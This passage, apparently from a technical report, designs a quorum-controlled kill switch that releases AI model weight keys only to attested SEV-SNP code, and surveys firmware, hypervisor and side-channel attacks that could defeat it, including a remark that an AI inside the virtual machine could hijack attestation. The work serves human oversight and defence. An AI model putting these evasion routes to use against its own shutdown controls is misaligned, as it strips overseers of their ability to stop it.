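A VCEK identifies the individual chip. For cloud providers that don't want to reveal which machine a customer is using, AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a separate seed for each provider, derives a secret from the seed and the TCB version, and encrypts the secret for a particular chip. The provider then loads it into that chip. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) places VLEKs under their own intermediate key, below the same root as VCEKs.

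A VLEK doesn't identify the chip, which Asad and colleagues consider the only difference between the two keys. That difference matters to a kill switch because signers who don't know the chip can't count how many processors have received a model's key or exclude one they suspect. A leaked VLEK also seems to pose a greater risk. AMD derives the secret from the provider's seed and the TCB version, so all of the provider's machines on that version apparently share it. An attacker who extracted it from one chip could then forge reports that appear to come from any of those machines.

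Signers should therefore accept only reports signed with the VCEK, and each report shows which key signed it. A host can disable the VCEK for a virtual machine or turn off signing altogether, but then the signers receive no acceptable report and withhold the key.

### Checking a report

Asad and colleagues divide verification into six steps:

1. Receive the report from the virtual machine, preferably over an encrypted connection whose key appears in the report data.
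2. Read the chip's identity, the reported TCB version and the processor family.
3. Download the matching certificates and the list of revoked certificates from AMD.
4. Check the chain of certificates from AMD's root key to the VCEK. Confirm that the VCEK certificate names the same chip and TCB version as the report.
5. Use the VCEK to check the signature, which covers the first 672 bytes of the report.
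6. Check that the measurement, policy, report data and other fields contain the required values.

Steps 4 and 5 show only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. A host could pass both with a genuine report about a program it wrote itself. Step 6 detects this, and it depends more than any other step on the signers' own judgement.

The signers should keep their own trusted copy of AMD's root certificate. If they downloaded it each time, an attacker who controlled their connection could substitute a false root key and sign a complete set of false certificates with it. They can also store VCEK certificates in advance, including those for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet, so that lawful licence renewals can continue during an outage at AMD.

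AMD's revocation list may not help much against a single compromised chip. Revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The list can revoke an intermediate key, but that would affect every chip of the same product. Signers who learn that someone has extracted one chip's key should therefore block that chip's identity themselves.

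### Reproducible builds

Someone has to tell the signers which measurement to expect. They could accept a number from the developer, but then they would be trusting the developer's word about what the program does. If nine signers all rely on that number, one dishonest employee or infected computer at the developer could deceive the whole quorum.

Alternatively, each signer, or an expert they trust, can review the program's source code, compile it, and calculate the measurement independently. This only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible, because the compiler may insert the current time or arrange parts of a file differently on each run, or the build may download a newer version of a software library. A one-byte difference changes the measurement, and the signers would have no easy way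 to tell whether a harmless date or a backdoor caused it.

Developers therefore have to fix the version of every tool and library and remove anything that varies between builds. The free tool sev-snp-measure then calculates the expected measurement from the start-up firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the command line and the number of virtual processors. The measurement covers the starting state of every virtual processor, so the same program needs a separate approved measurement for each number of virtual processors it may run on.

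Signers also need the minimum firmware versions and other acceptable values. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025) proposes a standard format for publishing these reference values and the necessary keys. A common format would reduce mistakes, but signers would still have to decide whose values to trust.

### What a valid report doesn't prove

A valid report shows that a genuine AMD chip with certain firmware started a virtual machine with certain contents, as long as nobody has stolen the chip's signing key or broken its protections. It doesn't show that the program is correct. Reproducible builds let the signers match the report's measurement to source code, but someone still has to check that code for errors, such as accepting six signatures when it should require seven.

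A report also can't show that the program is still intact, because the measurement describes the machine at launch and never changes. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine through a flaw in its network software, a report requested the next day will contain the same measurement as before. Frequent reports with new nonces prove that the machine is still running, but they don't reveal a break-in.

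After breaking in, the attacker can also request a new report with their own public key in the report data, and the Secure Processor will sign it. Signers who trust that report would encrypt the model's key for the attacker. The signers' best protection is a small, carefully reviewed program that accepts as little outside input as possible.

An AI running in the same virtual machine could carry out this attack if it took control of the operating system. Privilege levels reduce the risk. One page of memory holds the keys that all four levels use to communicate with the Secure Processor, and the program at level 0 can make a private copy of its own key and then erase it from that page. Software at level 2 can then obtain only reports marked with level 2 or 3, which the signers can reject if they check the privilege-level field.

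## Joining the parts: a gate that releases model keys only to attested code with a quorum's approval

To restrain an unwilling host, the signers need a trustworthy program on the host's own server that controls access to the model's weights. This program, the gate, runs in a SEV-SNP virtual machine. It holds the key that decrypts the weights while a licence is valid, and erases the key when the licence expires. The protocol below is a reconstruction that joins parts published by different people. Each part works, but that doesn't prove the combination is secure.

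### Releasing a key to attested code

The gate's program can't contain the weight key at startup, because the host has a copy of the program and could read the key there. The gate must therefore receive the key after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design. A key management system, a server that stores keys and controls access to them, holds the weight key. The protected program sends the server an attestation report containing a fresh public key. The server checks the report, encrypts the weight key with that public key and returns the encrypted key through the host, which can't decrypt it.

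The weak point is whoever administers the key management system. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps its encrypted weights and its keys with one cloud provider. A thief who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the rule about who may decrypt and then read the weights without attestation. If the developer ran its own key server instead, it could still release the key without asking the signers, and a government could compel it to do so.

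Dividing the key among the signers removes the single administrator. Turnkey, a key-management company, does this with QuorumOS, a small operating system for TEEs. Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets* describes two groups that control each application. Members of the first sign a document specifying which program may run and with what settings. Members of the second hold Shamir shares of the application's key and send them only to a machine whose attestation shows it started with an approved document. In Turnkey's example, two of three engineers must approve the software and two of three security staff must release their shares.

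Turnkey's *QuorumOS is now open source* claims more than two years of production use for QuorumOS, a system similar to this part of the protocol. However, QuorumOS doesn't run on SEV-SNP. Turnkey's *QuorumOS* lists support for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as working and support for confidential virtual machines from Google and Microsoft as research.

A kill switch would also have to change how QuorumOS treats the key. Turnkey's customers want a key that lasts for years, so Turnkey lets a running machine pass the key to a new one without involving the people holding key shares when a server fails. If the gate allowed this, the host could use the signers' approval of one machine to run many copies. The gate must therefore never forward the key, and must erase it by a set deadline.

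### The protocol step by step

The example uses a 3-of-5 quorum and licences that last 24 hours. Before anything runs, the developer encrypts the weights with a random key and gives each of the five signers one Shamir share of that key. A protected machine can generate the key, split it and encrypt each share for its holder, as in Turnkey's system, so that no person has the whole key.

The gate's program contains the five signers' public keys and the rule that three must sign. The launch measurement therefore covers the signing rule as well as the code. If the host restores an old version that still lists a dismissed signer, the signers will no longer accept its measurement.

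1. The host starts the gate, and the AMD Secure Processor measures it. The gate doesn't have the weight key yet.
2. The gate creates a key pair and a nonce, and notes the time. Each signer sends the gate a nonce of their own.
3. The gate requests an attestation report. Half of the report data is a hash of the gate's public key, and the other half is a hash of all the nonces.
4. The gate sends each signer the report, the public key and the list of nonces. Each signer checks them independently.
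5. A signer who approves signs a licence that names the gate's measurement, the chip, the encrypted weight file, the gate's nonce and the expiry time. The signer also encrypts their key share with the gate's public key and sends both.
6. Once the gate has three valid signatures from different signers on the same licence, it combines three shares into the weight key and decrypts the weights.
7. Well before the licence expires, the gate creates a new nonce, collects new ones from the signers and repeats steps 3 to 5. It already has the weight key, so the signers send only their signatures.
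8. If the licence expires without a renewal, the gate erases the weight key and the decrypted weights, and the model stops.

The gate hashes the signers' five 32-byte nonces because together they take up 160 bytes, and the report data field holds only 64. Each signer checks that the list contains their own nonce, hashes the list and compares the result with the hash in the report. Asad and colleagues describe hashing as the standard way to fit a longer document into the field.

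Each licence expires 24 hours after the gate created its nonce, measured with Secure TSC. A new licence replaces the old deadline instead of adding to it, so the host can't gain extra time by collecting licences.

The licence has to name the weight file because the launch measurement doesn't cover it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. The signers then rarely have to review a new program, but an approved gate could load a model they don't know about.

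### A 3-of-5 quorum at work

At 08:00 on Monday, the gate creates its first nonce. Signers 1, 2 and 4 check the report, sign the licence and send their shares. The gate decrypts the weights, and the model may run until 08:00 on Tuesday.

#### A normal renewal

The gate requests a renewal at 20:00 on Monday. Signer 2 is asleep and signer 5 is offline, but signers 1, 3 and 4 approve. They don't have to be the same three who supplied the key shares. The new deadline is 20:00 on Tuesday, 24 hours after the new nonce was issued.

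#### A refusal

By Tuesday morning, signers 2, 3 and 5 have learned that the model has been breaking into other companies' systems. When the gate requests another renewal at 08:00, they refuse. Signers 1 and 4 have not seen the evidence and sign as usual, but two signatures are not enough. The model keeps running until 20:00, when the gate erases the key and the weights.

The host can restart the gate, but the gate then has no key and needs three shares. Only signers 1 and 4 are willing to send theirs. If signer 5 had also missed the evidence, the gate would have had three signatures and the model would have kept running.

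#### A replayed licence

The host has recorded all the messages. Just before the deadline on Tuesday, it gives the gate Monday evening's licence, which has three genuine signatures. The gate rejects the licence because its nonce differs from the one the gate created on Tuesday morning.

After the deadline, the host restarts the gate and sends it Monday morning's licence and the three encrypted shares. The restarted gate has a new nonce and a new key pair, so it rejects the licence and can't decrypt the shares. The private key that could decrypt them existed only in the earlier virtual machine's memory. This defence fails if the host can restore a snapshot of that machine, so the signers must require a policy that forbids saving or moving it.

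#### An altered gate

If the host changes the gate's program to ignore deadlines, SEV-SNP will still run it, but its measurement won't match the approved one, so the signers will send neither signatures nor key shares. The host could also make the program skip the signature check, but the program still wouldn't have a key to decrypt the weights.

The host could run a genuine gate next to the altered one and send the signers the genuine gate's report with the altered gate's public key, so that they would encrypt their shares for the altered gate. The signers would hash that key, see that the hash didn't match the report data, and refuse to send their shares.

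### Why signatures alone are not enough

If the signers sent only signatures and the gate got the weight key from somewhere else, the design would be simpler, but the quorum's power would depend entirely on the gate's signature check and on whoever else could supply the key.

For example, the gate could save the weight key on the host's disk, encrypted with a key that SEV-SNP derives from the chip's secrets. Only the gate could decrypt it, and only on that chip. After a restart, the gate would recover the weight key by itself and wait for three signatures before using it. If the programmer forgot to check that the signatures come from different people, one dishonest signer could sign three times and the model would run. If the gate instead needed key shares at every start, the same mistake wouldn't let that signer run the model, because the gate would still lack two shares.

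A share has no expiry date and does not specify a chip or model. Once the gate has combined three shares, it can decrypt the weights for as long as it keeps the key, and only its own code makes it stop. The shares prevent an unapproved program from getting the key, and the signed licences limit how long an approved program may use it. A host that breaks into an approved gate while the key is in memory escapes both controls.

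The signers can protect the shares more strictly than the signing keys, because they need the shares only when a gate starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest something similar for particularly risky models, keeping the key management system offline until a machine has to decrypt the weights. Signers could keep their shares in a safe and their signing keys on devices they use every day, but after a power cut at the host's site, a lawful service would stay down until three people had opened their safes.

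An encrypted share also gives outsiders very little information about who approved a run. In Turnkey's system, members who send a share therefore also sign the document describing the program, which leaves a record of who approved it.

### Why each signer should verify separately

Checking an attestation report takes some expertise, so the five signers might all use the same verification service. An attacker who took over that service could make it approve the altered gate for all of them. The signers would then release all five shares to the host in good faith, and the 3-of-5 quorum would protect against this attack no better than a single signer.

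Under a 3-of-5 rule, no service should verify attestation reports for more than two signers. A service used by three signers could get a false gate approved. It could also shut down a lawful model by wrongly rejecting the model's reports, since three refusals block a renewal.

Turnkey's *Quorum deployments* explains that the company's operators build a new version of an application themselves and compare the result with the attestation before sending their shares. Signers of a kill switch should do roughly the same on their own computers, ideally with checking software from more than one author.

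Turnkey also offers to hold the operators' keys. Its tool checks the attestation, and its protected machines re-encrypt the share for the new machine. This is convenient for a company whose staff trust each other. But if three signers of a kill switch used it, a flaw at Turnkey or a court order against Turnkey could affect enough shares to release the weights.

The five signers will not be fully independent, because they all rely on AMD's root key and approve the same source code. At least some of them therefore need their own code reviewers.

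### Which reports the signers should accept

The signers should agree on a written policy before releasing a share. Each rule in the table prevents something a host could otherwise do with a genuine AMD processor.

| Check | Rule | What the host could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Only a VCEK, from a chip on the signers' list | Run the genuine gate on machines that the signers don't know about |
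| Processor family | No first-generation SEV-SNP chips | Forge reports with secrets extracted from such a chip |
| TCB version | Every component at or above the minimum for its family, both now and at launch | Start the gate on firmware with a known flaw |
| Debugging | Off | Have the Secure Processor decrypt the gate's memory |
| Migration agent | Not allowed | Move a gate that holds the weight key to another server |
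| Page swapping | Disabled, where the firmware offers this | Move encrypted pages around to learn about their contents |

The list of chips is important because a correct measurement doesn't show who is running the machine. On Amazon's cloud, where anyone could start an enclave with identical settings, Turnkey's *qos_core 0.7.0* also checks for an identifier that belongs to the operator's own account. With SEV-SNP, the chip's identity can serve this purpose. If a host buys 500 more servers and starts the genuine gate on each, all 500 reports will have the correct measurement. Signers who have listed 16 chips can refuse the rest, and they know that at most 16 processors have received the key.

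The gate must explicitly request a signature from the VCEK because, according to AMD, the firmware signs with the VLEK by default if the cloud provider has loaded one. The host can also have the firmware replace the chip's identity in the report with zeros, and the signers should reject any such report.

AMD's specification defines the parts of the TCB version but doesn't set minimum values. The signers have to choose these minimums using AMD's security bulletins, with a separate set for each processor family.

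If the signers raise the minimum firmware version without notice, they can also shut down lawful users, because every machine that hasn't yet installed the new firmware will fail its next renewal. For an ordinary flaw, a deadline of a week or two to update seems reasonable. If attackers are already using the flaw to steal keys, the signers may have to raise the minimum immediately and accept the outage.

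### The identity block as a launch permit

The identity block lets the Secure Processor refuse to start a virtual machine whose measurement or policy differs from those in a signed statement. AMD's specification uses an ordinary ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve for this statement. A threshold ECDSA scheme produces signatures that look like those of a single signer, so in principle three of the five signers could sign an identity block together, and existing AMD processors would enforce their decision. This is an inference from how the two technologies work, and AMD does not describe this use. The signers would also need threshold software that supports P-384.

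The permit would be very broad. The block contains the expected measurement, the policy, version numbers for the program and the block's format, and two labels that the firmware doesn't interpret. It doesn't name a chip and has no nonce or expiry date, so the host could use the same block to start the program on any number of compatible AMD servers, even years after the signers had changed their minds. By signing a block, the signers would therefore approve a program, much as Turnkey's first group does, but they would still need licences to control each run.

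The signers can't recall a block, but they can make an old one useless by refusing to send shares to any gate whose attestation report shows a program version number below a set minimum.

AMD also allows a second key, the author key, to certify the key that signs the block. The quorum could hold the author key and certify a signing key for the developer, who could then release updates without the signers' approval. But the developer could remove the expiry check the same way, so this arrangement is safe only if the signers keep checking the measurement themselves.

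A bigger weakness is that the block is optional. It restrains the host only if something the host needs is withheld unless the report contains the right hash of the block's signing key. In this design the host needs the key shares, so the block works only if the signers refuse to send them to a machine whose report lacks that hash.

If the quorum signs every block itself, the signers can check that one hash instead of a list of measurements, but they have to set up and protect a threshold ECDSA key. A small group with one or two approved gates could reasonably do without the block.

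Access to data on the disk can also depend on the block. When a protected program asks the firmware for a derived encryption key, the firmware always mixes in the author key or, if there isn't one, the key that signed the block. If the host restarted the machine without the block, or with one it had signed itself, the program would get a different key and couldn't read its old files. This would help protect the gate's logs from an unapproved program. The gate shouldn't store the weight key this way, because an approved gate could then recover it after a restart without the signers' shares.

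### The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security prototype

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security built a simpler switch of this kind, called AIGovTool. In their scenario, a custodian owns a valuable model and leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own servers but must not be able to copy the weights. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggests that the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies on these terms.

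Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the prototype, which uses Intel's SGX on a server processor. The protected program starts without a model and contacts the custodian's server, which checks the program's attestation and sends the model over an encrypted connection. The custodian limits the number of queries, and before answering each one, the program checks with the custodian's server that the limit hasn't been reached. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

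To stop the model, the custodian shuts down their own server. The protected program can no longer get approval, so it refuses every query. This is much faster than waiting for a one-day licence to expire, and the borrower can't prevent it by blocking messages. But the model also stops whenever the custodian's server or network connection fails, even for a minute.

The project demonstrated attested release of a model to an untrusted host and a switch that stops the model when messages don't arrive. One custodian decides everything instead of a quorum, so a thief or an official who controls that custodian's server controls the switch. The prototype didn't use SEV-SNP, and it ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. In Mithril Security's description, the program refuses queries after a shutdown, but the description doesn't mention erasing the model. Erasure would matter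 if the borrower later found a way into the protected memory.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily ready for use, because the processor's performance was limited and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the software it built the prototype on, and has moved on to a successor that supports AI chips.

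### Weights that exist outside the gate

The gate can stop a model only if nobody has a readable copy of the weights elsewhere, and in practice somebody usually does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that developers normally finish training a model before they encrypt it for use in a protected machine. By then, the weights have spent months in readable form on the developer's storage. A host that obtained an insecure backup from that period could run the model on any suitable machine without contacting the signers.

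The developer can reduce this risk by tightening security on the training servers and destroying all unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, but the signers would have to trust that it had done so. A stronger method is to train the model inside protected machines from the beginning and encrypt it before it leaves them, so that even the developer never has a readable copy. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends confidential computing for models that need its two highest levels of security, with the encryption key generated and kept inside the TEE. It also wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks, which AMD excludes from SEV-SNP's threat model.

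The gate must not leak the weights. Its program has to decrypt them and pass them to the AI chip, which needs its own protection, but it must send only the model's answers to the outside world. A leftover debugging function, or a crash report that includes part of the memory, could give the host a readable copy. The gate is useless for a model whose developer has already published the weights.

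## Firmware and hypervisor attacks on SEV-SNP

The gate protects a model only if its attestation report is genuine and the processor keeps the host out of the gate's memory. Researchers have violated both conditions on AMD processors, using only software that the host controls.

Some attacks let the host forge a report without running a gate. The host fills in the approved measurement, the signers' nonces and a public key of its choice, and the signers send their key shares straight to it. Other attacks break the isolation of a machine whose report is true. The approved gate starts correctly, but the host can then alter its memory or read its keys. Still others leave the isolation intact but reveal secrets through timing, power use or patterns in the encrypted memory.

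The boundaries aren't strict. For example, a host that can alter a running gate can make it request a genuine report containing the host's public key.

AMD has released three generations of server processors with SEV-SNP, and researchers usually call them by codename: Milan (EPYC 7003), Genoa (EPYC 9004 and related series) and Turin (EPYC 9005).

### The extraction of Milan's root seed

Each chip derives its VCEK, the key that signs its attestation reports, from a secret seed stored in its fuses. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered this seed from a Milan processor using only software. Earlier researchers had recovered it by disturbing the chip's voltage, which normally requires opening the server. Shen and Qin needed only administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite the memory chip that stores its start-up firmware, an ability that server management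 tools provide.

Shen and Qin's attack combines two flaws. The first, MilanLaunchy, lets an attacker run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor. Milan's built-in boot code checks AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but doesn't check the result after decryption, so an attacker who interferes with the decryption can change what runs. AMD had disclosed this weakness in 2021 without technical details, and they were the first to show it was exploitable.

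MilanLaunchy does limited damage by itself. It works only with old firmware, so the attacker can forge reports only for old versions, and signers can refuse those reports.

The second flaw, BadFuse, removes that limit. The chip prevents firmware from reading the seed after the first stage of start-up, but firmware can still write to the fuses that hold the seed and other security settings. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use this write access to recover the entire seed. With it, they could compute the chip's signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released.

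Both methods permanently change some of the chip's fuses, so someone inspecting the chip might find evidence of the theft. Signers who only receive reports over a network would see nothing wrong.

#### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD first set publication for February 24, then asked to delay it until May 12 because the flaw also affected its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on April 8. On April 29, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse requires an attacker to first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

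AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first flaw a legacy attack, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Asad and colleagues also describe it as patched. But according to Shen and Qin, it is permanently exploitable. Nobody can change the boot code in existing chips, and Milan has no way to stop a host from reinstalling an older bootloader.

These accounts are compatible, because AMD's patch protects a server only while it runs the newer firmware. A host that wants to defeat a kill switch can go back to the old firmware, extract the seed and then update again. AMD's reason for taking no action is weak because, although the attack begins with a known flaw, the attacker can restore that flaw at will.

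### What signers can do about forged reports

Raising the minimum firmware version doesn't help once an attacker has the root seed. If the signers require version 29 of the SEV-SNP firmware, the attacker writes 29 in the report and signs it with the key for version 29. If the signers raise the minimum to 30, the attacker computes the key for version 30, and AMD's server supplies a matching certificate.

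Every other field in the forged report is just as unreliable, including the measurement, the policy and the list of active security fixes. A fresh nonce proves only that the forger wrote the report recently. The quorum doesn't help either, because five signers checking the report on separate computers with different software would all accept its valid signature.

#### Refusing a processor family

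Refusing all Milan processors stops the forger, because a Milan seed can only produce signatures that trace back to AMD's root key for Milan, so the forger can't pretend to have a Genoa or Turin chip. Signers should identify the processor family from the certificate chain, not from the model number in the attestation report, because a forger can write any number there. Honest hosts with Milan servers would have to buy newer machines.

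Genoa and Turin also check the firmware after decrypting it, which Shen and Qin say closes the first flaw. However, Shen and Qin extracted a seed only from Milan, and it's unclear whether the newer chips protect their fuses better. Fuse protection would matter if an attacker found another way to run code on the Secure Processor.

In May, AMD (2026) disclosed such a flaw, which could let a host administrator run code on the Secure Processor of EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 chips. AMD warned that attackers could read and alter protected virtual machines but didn't mention forged reports. Because the Secure Processor's firmware signs the reports, signers should assume that an attacker could forge them for the affected versions. Requiring a higher minimum version should work against this flaw, provided the attacker can't reach the root seed.

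#### Revoking one chip

AMD can't use its revocation list to revoke an individual chip. It could use the list to revoke the whole Milan family, but it did not propose this in its reply to Shen and Qin.

Signers can still block a chip's identity themselves, but they have to know that someone has stolen its seed, and they can't tell this from forged reports. A list of approved chips is somewhat better, because a host that buys an old processor and extracts its seed can't use it to impersonate a chip on the list. But the host also owns the listed chips, and if those are Milan processors, it can extract their seeds instead.

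Someone with a Milan chip's seed might also be able to recover the VLEK, the signing key that AMD issues to a whole cloud provider, because, according to Shen and Qin, AMD uses the VCEK to protect the VLEK on its way to each chip. The researchers didn't demonstrate this attack, but the risk is another reason for signers to reject reports signed with a VLEK.

For the hardware, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses. They also suggest enforcing the error checks that AMD designed for the seed but left disabled, since these would detect most tampering. Another option is to derive the signing key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Malicious firmware would then get a different key, but newer firmware could no longer reproduce the keys of older versions.

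### True reports from machines with broken isolation

A host can also attack a gate that has started correctly and holds a valid licence. If the host can read the gate's memory, it can copy the weight key. If it can only alter the memory, it may still be able to change the licence's deadline or make the gate reveal the key.

#### Attacks on start-up and on the processor

Two attacks by researchers at ETH Zurich interfere with the server as it starts. SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table to keep the hypervisor from tampering with private memory, but the Secure Processor must first create that table. One of the attacks, RMPocalypse, exploits a gap in this process to control part of the table's initial contents. The researchers could then tamper with protected machines and steal all their secrets with a 100% success rate, according to The Hacker News (2025). Server maker MiTAC Computing reports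 that AMD reproduced the problem and released fixes. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists all three generations as affected.

The other start-up attack, Fabricked, changes how the processor routes memory traffic between its internal parts. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the problem affects "some Zen 5-based products", meaning Turin's generation, but it also lists fixes for Milan and Genoa, so signers should set new minimum firmware versions for all three.

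Other attacks change the behaviour of the processor's main cores. EntrySign, which Google researchers discovered, lets a host administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. StackWarp corrupts a virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that holds the address of a program's temporary data. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the attack affects a virtual machine that shares a processor core with the attacker's code. Signers could therefore also prevent it by accepting only servers that run one thread per core, a setting the attestation report shows.

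CacheWarp makes the processor lose a virtual machine's recent changes to memory, so the machine reads old data. In principle, a gate could mark its licence as expired, read the old value a moment later and continue running the model. Eviden's *CacheWrap* reports that Genoa is not affected. But AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, published in June 2026, describes a flaw in Genoa and Turin with a similar effect. A malicious hypervisor can make the Secure Processor copy out-of-date memory, although the attack depends on precise timing.

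AMD's severity scores can give signers a false sense of safety. On the industry's ten-point scale, RMPocalypse and Fabricked score 5.9 and StackWarp scores 4.6. The scale gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights, which makes sense for a company trying to keep intruders off its servers, but a host that wants to defeat a kill switch already has those rights.

#### Attacks through the gate's own operating system

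Heckler and WeSee use interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current work and run a particular piece of code. The hypervisor needs to send some interrupts to a virtual machine, for example when network data arrives. In Heckler, the hypervisor sends misleading interrupts to exploit the code that handles them.

The WeSee attack fakes the signal a virtual machine normally receives when it needs the hypervisor's help. The machine runs its handler for this signal without checking whether the cause is genuine (Keshri, 2024). Tenable's *CVE-2024-25742* lists Linux versions before 6.9 as vulnerable.

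Signers can handle these attacks more easily because the fix is in the gate's own software. The launch measurement covers the Linux kernel, so the signers can withdraw approval from every gate with a vulnerable kernel.

Hardware settings can provide a second layer of defence. Asad and colleagues describe a mode in which the hypervisor can send only one kind of signal, and the virtual machine decides how to respond. On newer processors, the virtual machine can instead list the interrupts it will accept, and the hardware blocks the others. In either case, the hypervisor can still delay a signal.

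BadAML attacks a virtual machine through the tables that the host supplies to describe the machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, and Shen and Qin report that a malicious host can use them to insert code into the kernel. The launch measurement doesn't include the tables, so the attestation report still looks correct. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to limit such attacks, but this protects a gate at privilege level 0 only if the code at that level doesn't run programs from the tables.

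### Secrets that leak while the isolation holds

A hypervisor can learn something about a gate without reading its memory. It can interrupt the machine after nearly every instruction and measure how long each step takes. It can also watch the processor's power use and its performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. Shen and Qin cite studies in which researchers extracted cryptographic secrets in these ways.

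The hypervisor can also look for repeated ciphertext in the encrypted memory. If a gate repeatedly stores one of two values depending on the next bit of a key, the hypervisor may be able to work out the key from the order in which the two ciphertexts appear. Heracles is an attack of this general type, in which the attacker chooses some of the data that the processor encrypts.

On newer processors, ciphertext hiding closes this channel. Asad and colleagues report that AMD added the option to disable page swapping after researchers exploited swapping in a similar attack.

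AMD relies on programmers to prevent most other leaks. Its list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes at least five from between October 2024 and May 2026 on side channels in server processors. *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, one of the latest, places all the techniques it covers outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD advises developers to write constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secrets it handles, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

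Small secrets are the most exposed. A host that could learn one bit a minute would have a 256-bit weight key in a little over four hours, well within a one-day licence. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights at that rate would take about 15 million years, but the host already has the encrypted weights and needs only the key to decrypt them.

The gate can reduce this risk by erasing the weight key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, instead of keeping it until the licence expires. If the gate restarts, it has to collect new shares anyway. It should also erase the private key it used to receive the shares, because the host may have recorded the encrypted shares and could decrypt them later if that private key leaked.

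### Fixes and their limits

The table covers the other named attacks. None of them requires physical access to the server.

| Attack | Access | Processors | Property lost | AMD's response | Consequence for a kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign | Host administrator | All three generations | Confidentiality and integrity | AMD released new microcode, and new firmware for some models | Host can take over a licensed gate; require the fixed versions |
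| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor, during start-up | All three generations | Integrity; researchers also stole secrets | Fixes released, according to MiTAC Computing | Host can alter a gate or steal its key; require the fixed firmware |
| Fabricked | Host administrator, during start-up | Fixes cover all three generations | Integrity | AMD released new firmware | Host may be able to alter a gate; require the fixed firmware |
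| StackWarp | Hypervisor, on the same processor core | All three generations | Integrity | AMD released new microcode | Host may divert the gate's program; require the fix or one thread per core |
| CacheWarp | Hypervisor | Milan, among SEV-SNP chips | Integrity | New microcode for Milan, according to Eviden | Gate may act on old data; refusing Milan removes the risk |
| Heckler | Hypervisor that sends interrupts | Depends on the gate's kernel | Integrity | AMD published a notice on interrupt attacks in April 2024 | Host may manipulate the gate; approve only a repaired kernel |
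| WeSee | Hypervisor that sends a false signal | Depends on the gate's kernel | Integrity | Same notice; Tenable lists Linux before 6.9 as affected | Same as for Heckler |
| BadAML | Host that supplies hardware tables | Depends on the gate's software | Integrity | No notice title from AMD mentions it | Host can insert code despite a correct measurement; isolate the gate from the kernel |
| Heracles and other ciphertext side channels | Hypervisor that can see encrypted memory | Older chips, and newer ones without ciphertext hiding | Confidentiality | Ciphertext hiding and a ban on moving pages, according to Asad and colleagues | Weight key may leak; require both settings |

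For most attacks on isolation, signers can wait for a fix and then raise the minimum version they accept. AMD fixes different flaws in different components, so signers need a separate minimum for each component. To exclude Fabricked, StackWarp and the Secure Processor flaw of May 2026 on a standard Turin chip, they must require at least version 5 of the SEV-SNP firmware, version 2 of the Secure Processor's operating system and version 51 (in hexadecimal) of the microcode.

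A version number may also fail to show that a fix is complete. AMD's *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* describes a flaw whose fix requires both new firmware and an operating-system update. AMD gave this fix its own bit in the attestation report's mitigation vector, so signers should check that bit too. For StackWarp on EPYC 8004 processors, AMD lists no version number that signers could check in a report.

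Signers who wait for a public announcement may learn of a flaw months after the host operator does. AMD gave server manufacturers its main fixes for Fabricked between November 26 and December 15, 2025, but didn't publicly disclose the flaw until April 14, 2026. It released the microcode fix for StackWarp six months before announcing that flaw.

The first announcement of a flaw can also omit affected products, as happened with EntrySign. Google reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and it became public on February 3, 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). AMD didn't add Turin's generation to the list of affected products until April 7, so signers who followed its original notice would have treated Turin as safe for two months.

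Signers should therefore require recent firmware even when no one has announced a flaw. A deadline of two or three months after each release seems reasonable, because server manufacturers first have to turn AMD's fixes into updates for their own machines.

More flaws are likely. AMD disclosed new threats to the integrity of SEV-SNP machines in at least six of the eight months from November 2025, when it published *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, to June 2026.

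Patching and raising the minimum version can't recover data a host has already taken, such as a copy of the weights.

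## Physical attacks by whoever holds the machine

A host that keeps the server in its own building can attack the hardware directly. Researchers have done this to AMD processors with equipment that cost between $10 and $1,000. Most of these attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

### Why encrypted memory is still exposed

A processor and its memory chips exchange data over a set of wires called the memory bus. SEV-SNP encrypts the private data that crosses the bus, but someone who watches or alters the traffic can exploit two weaknesses.

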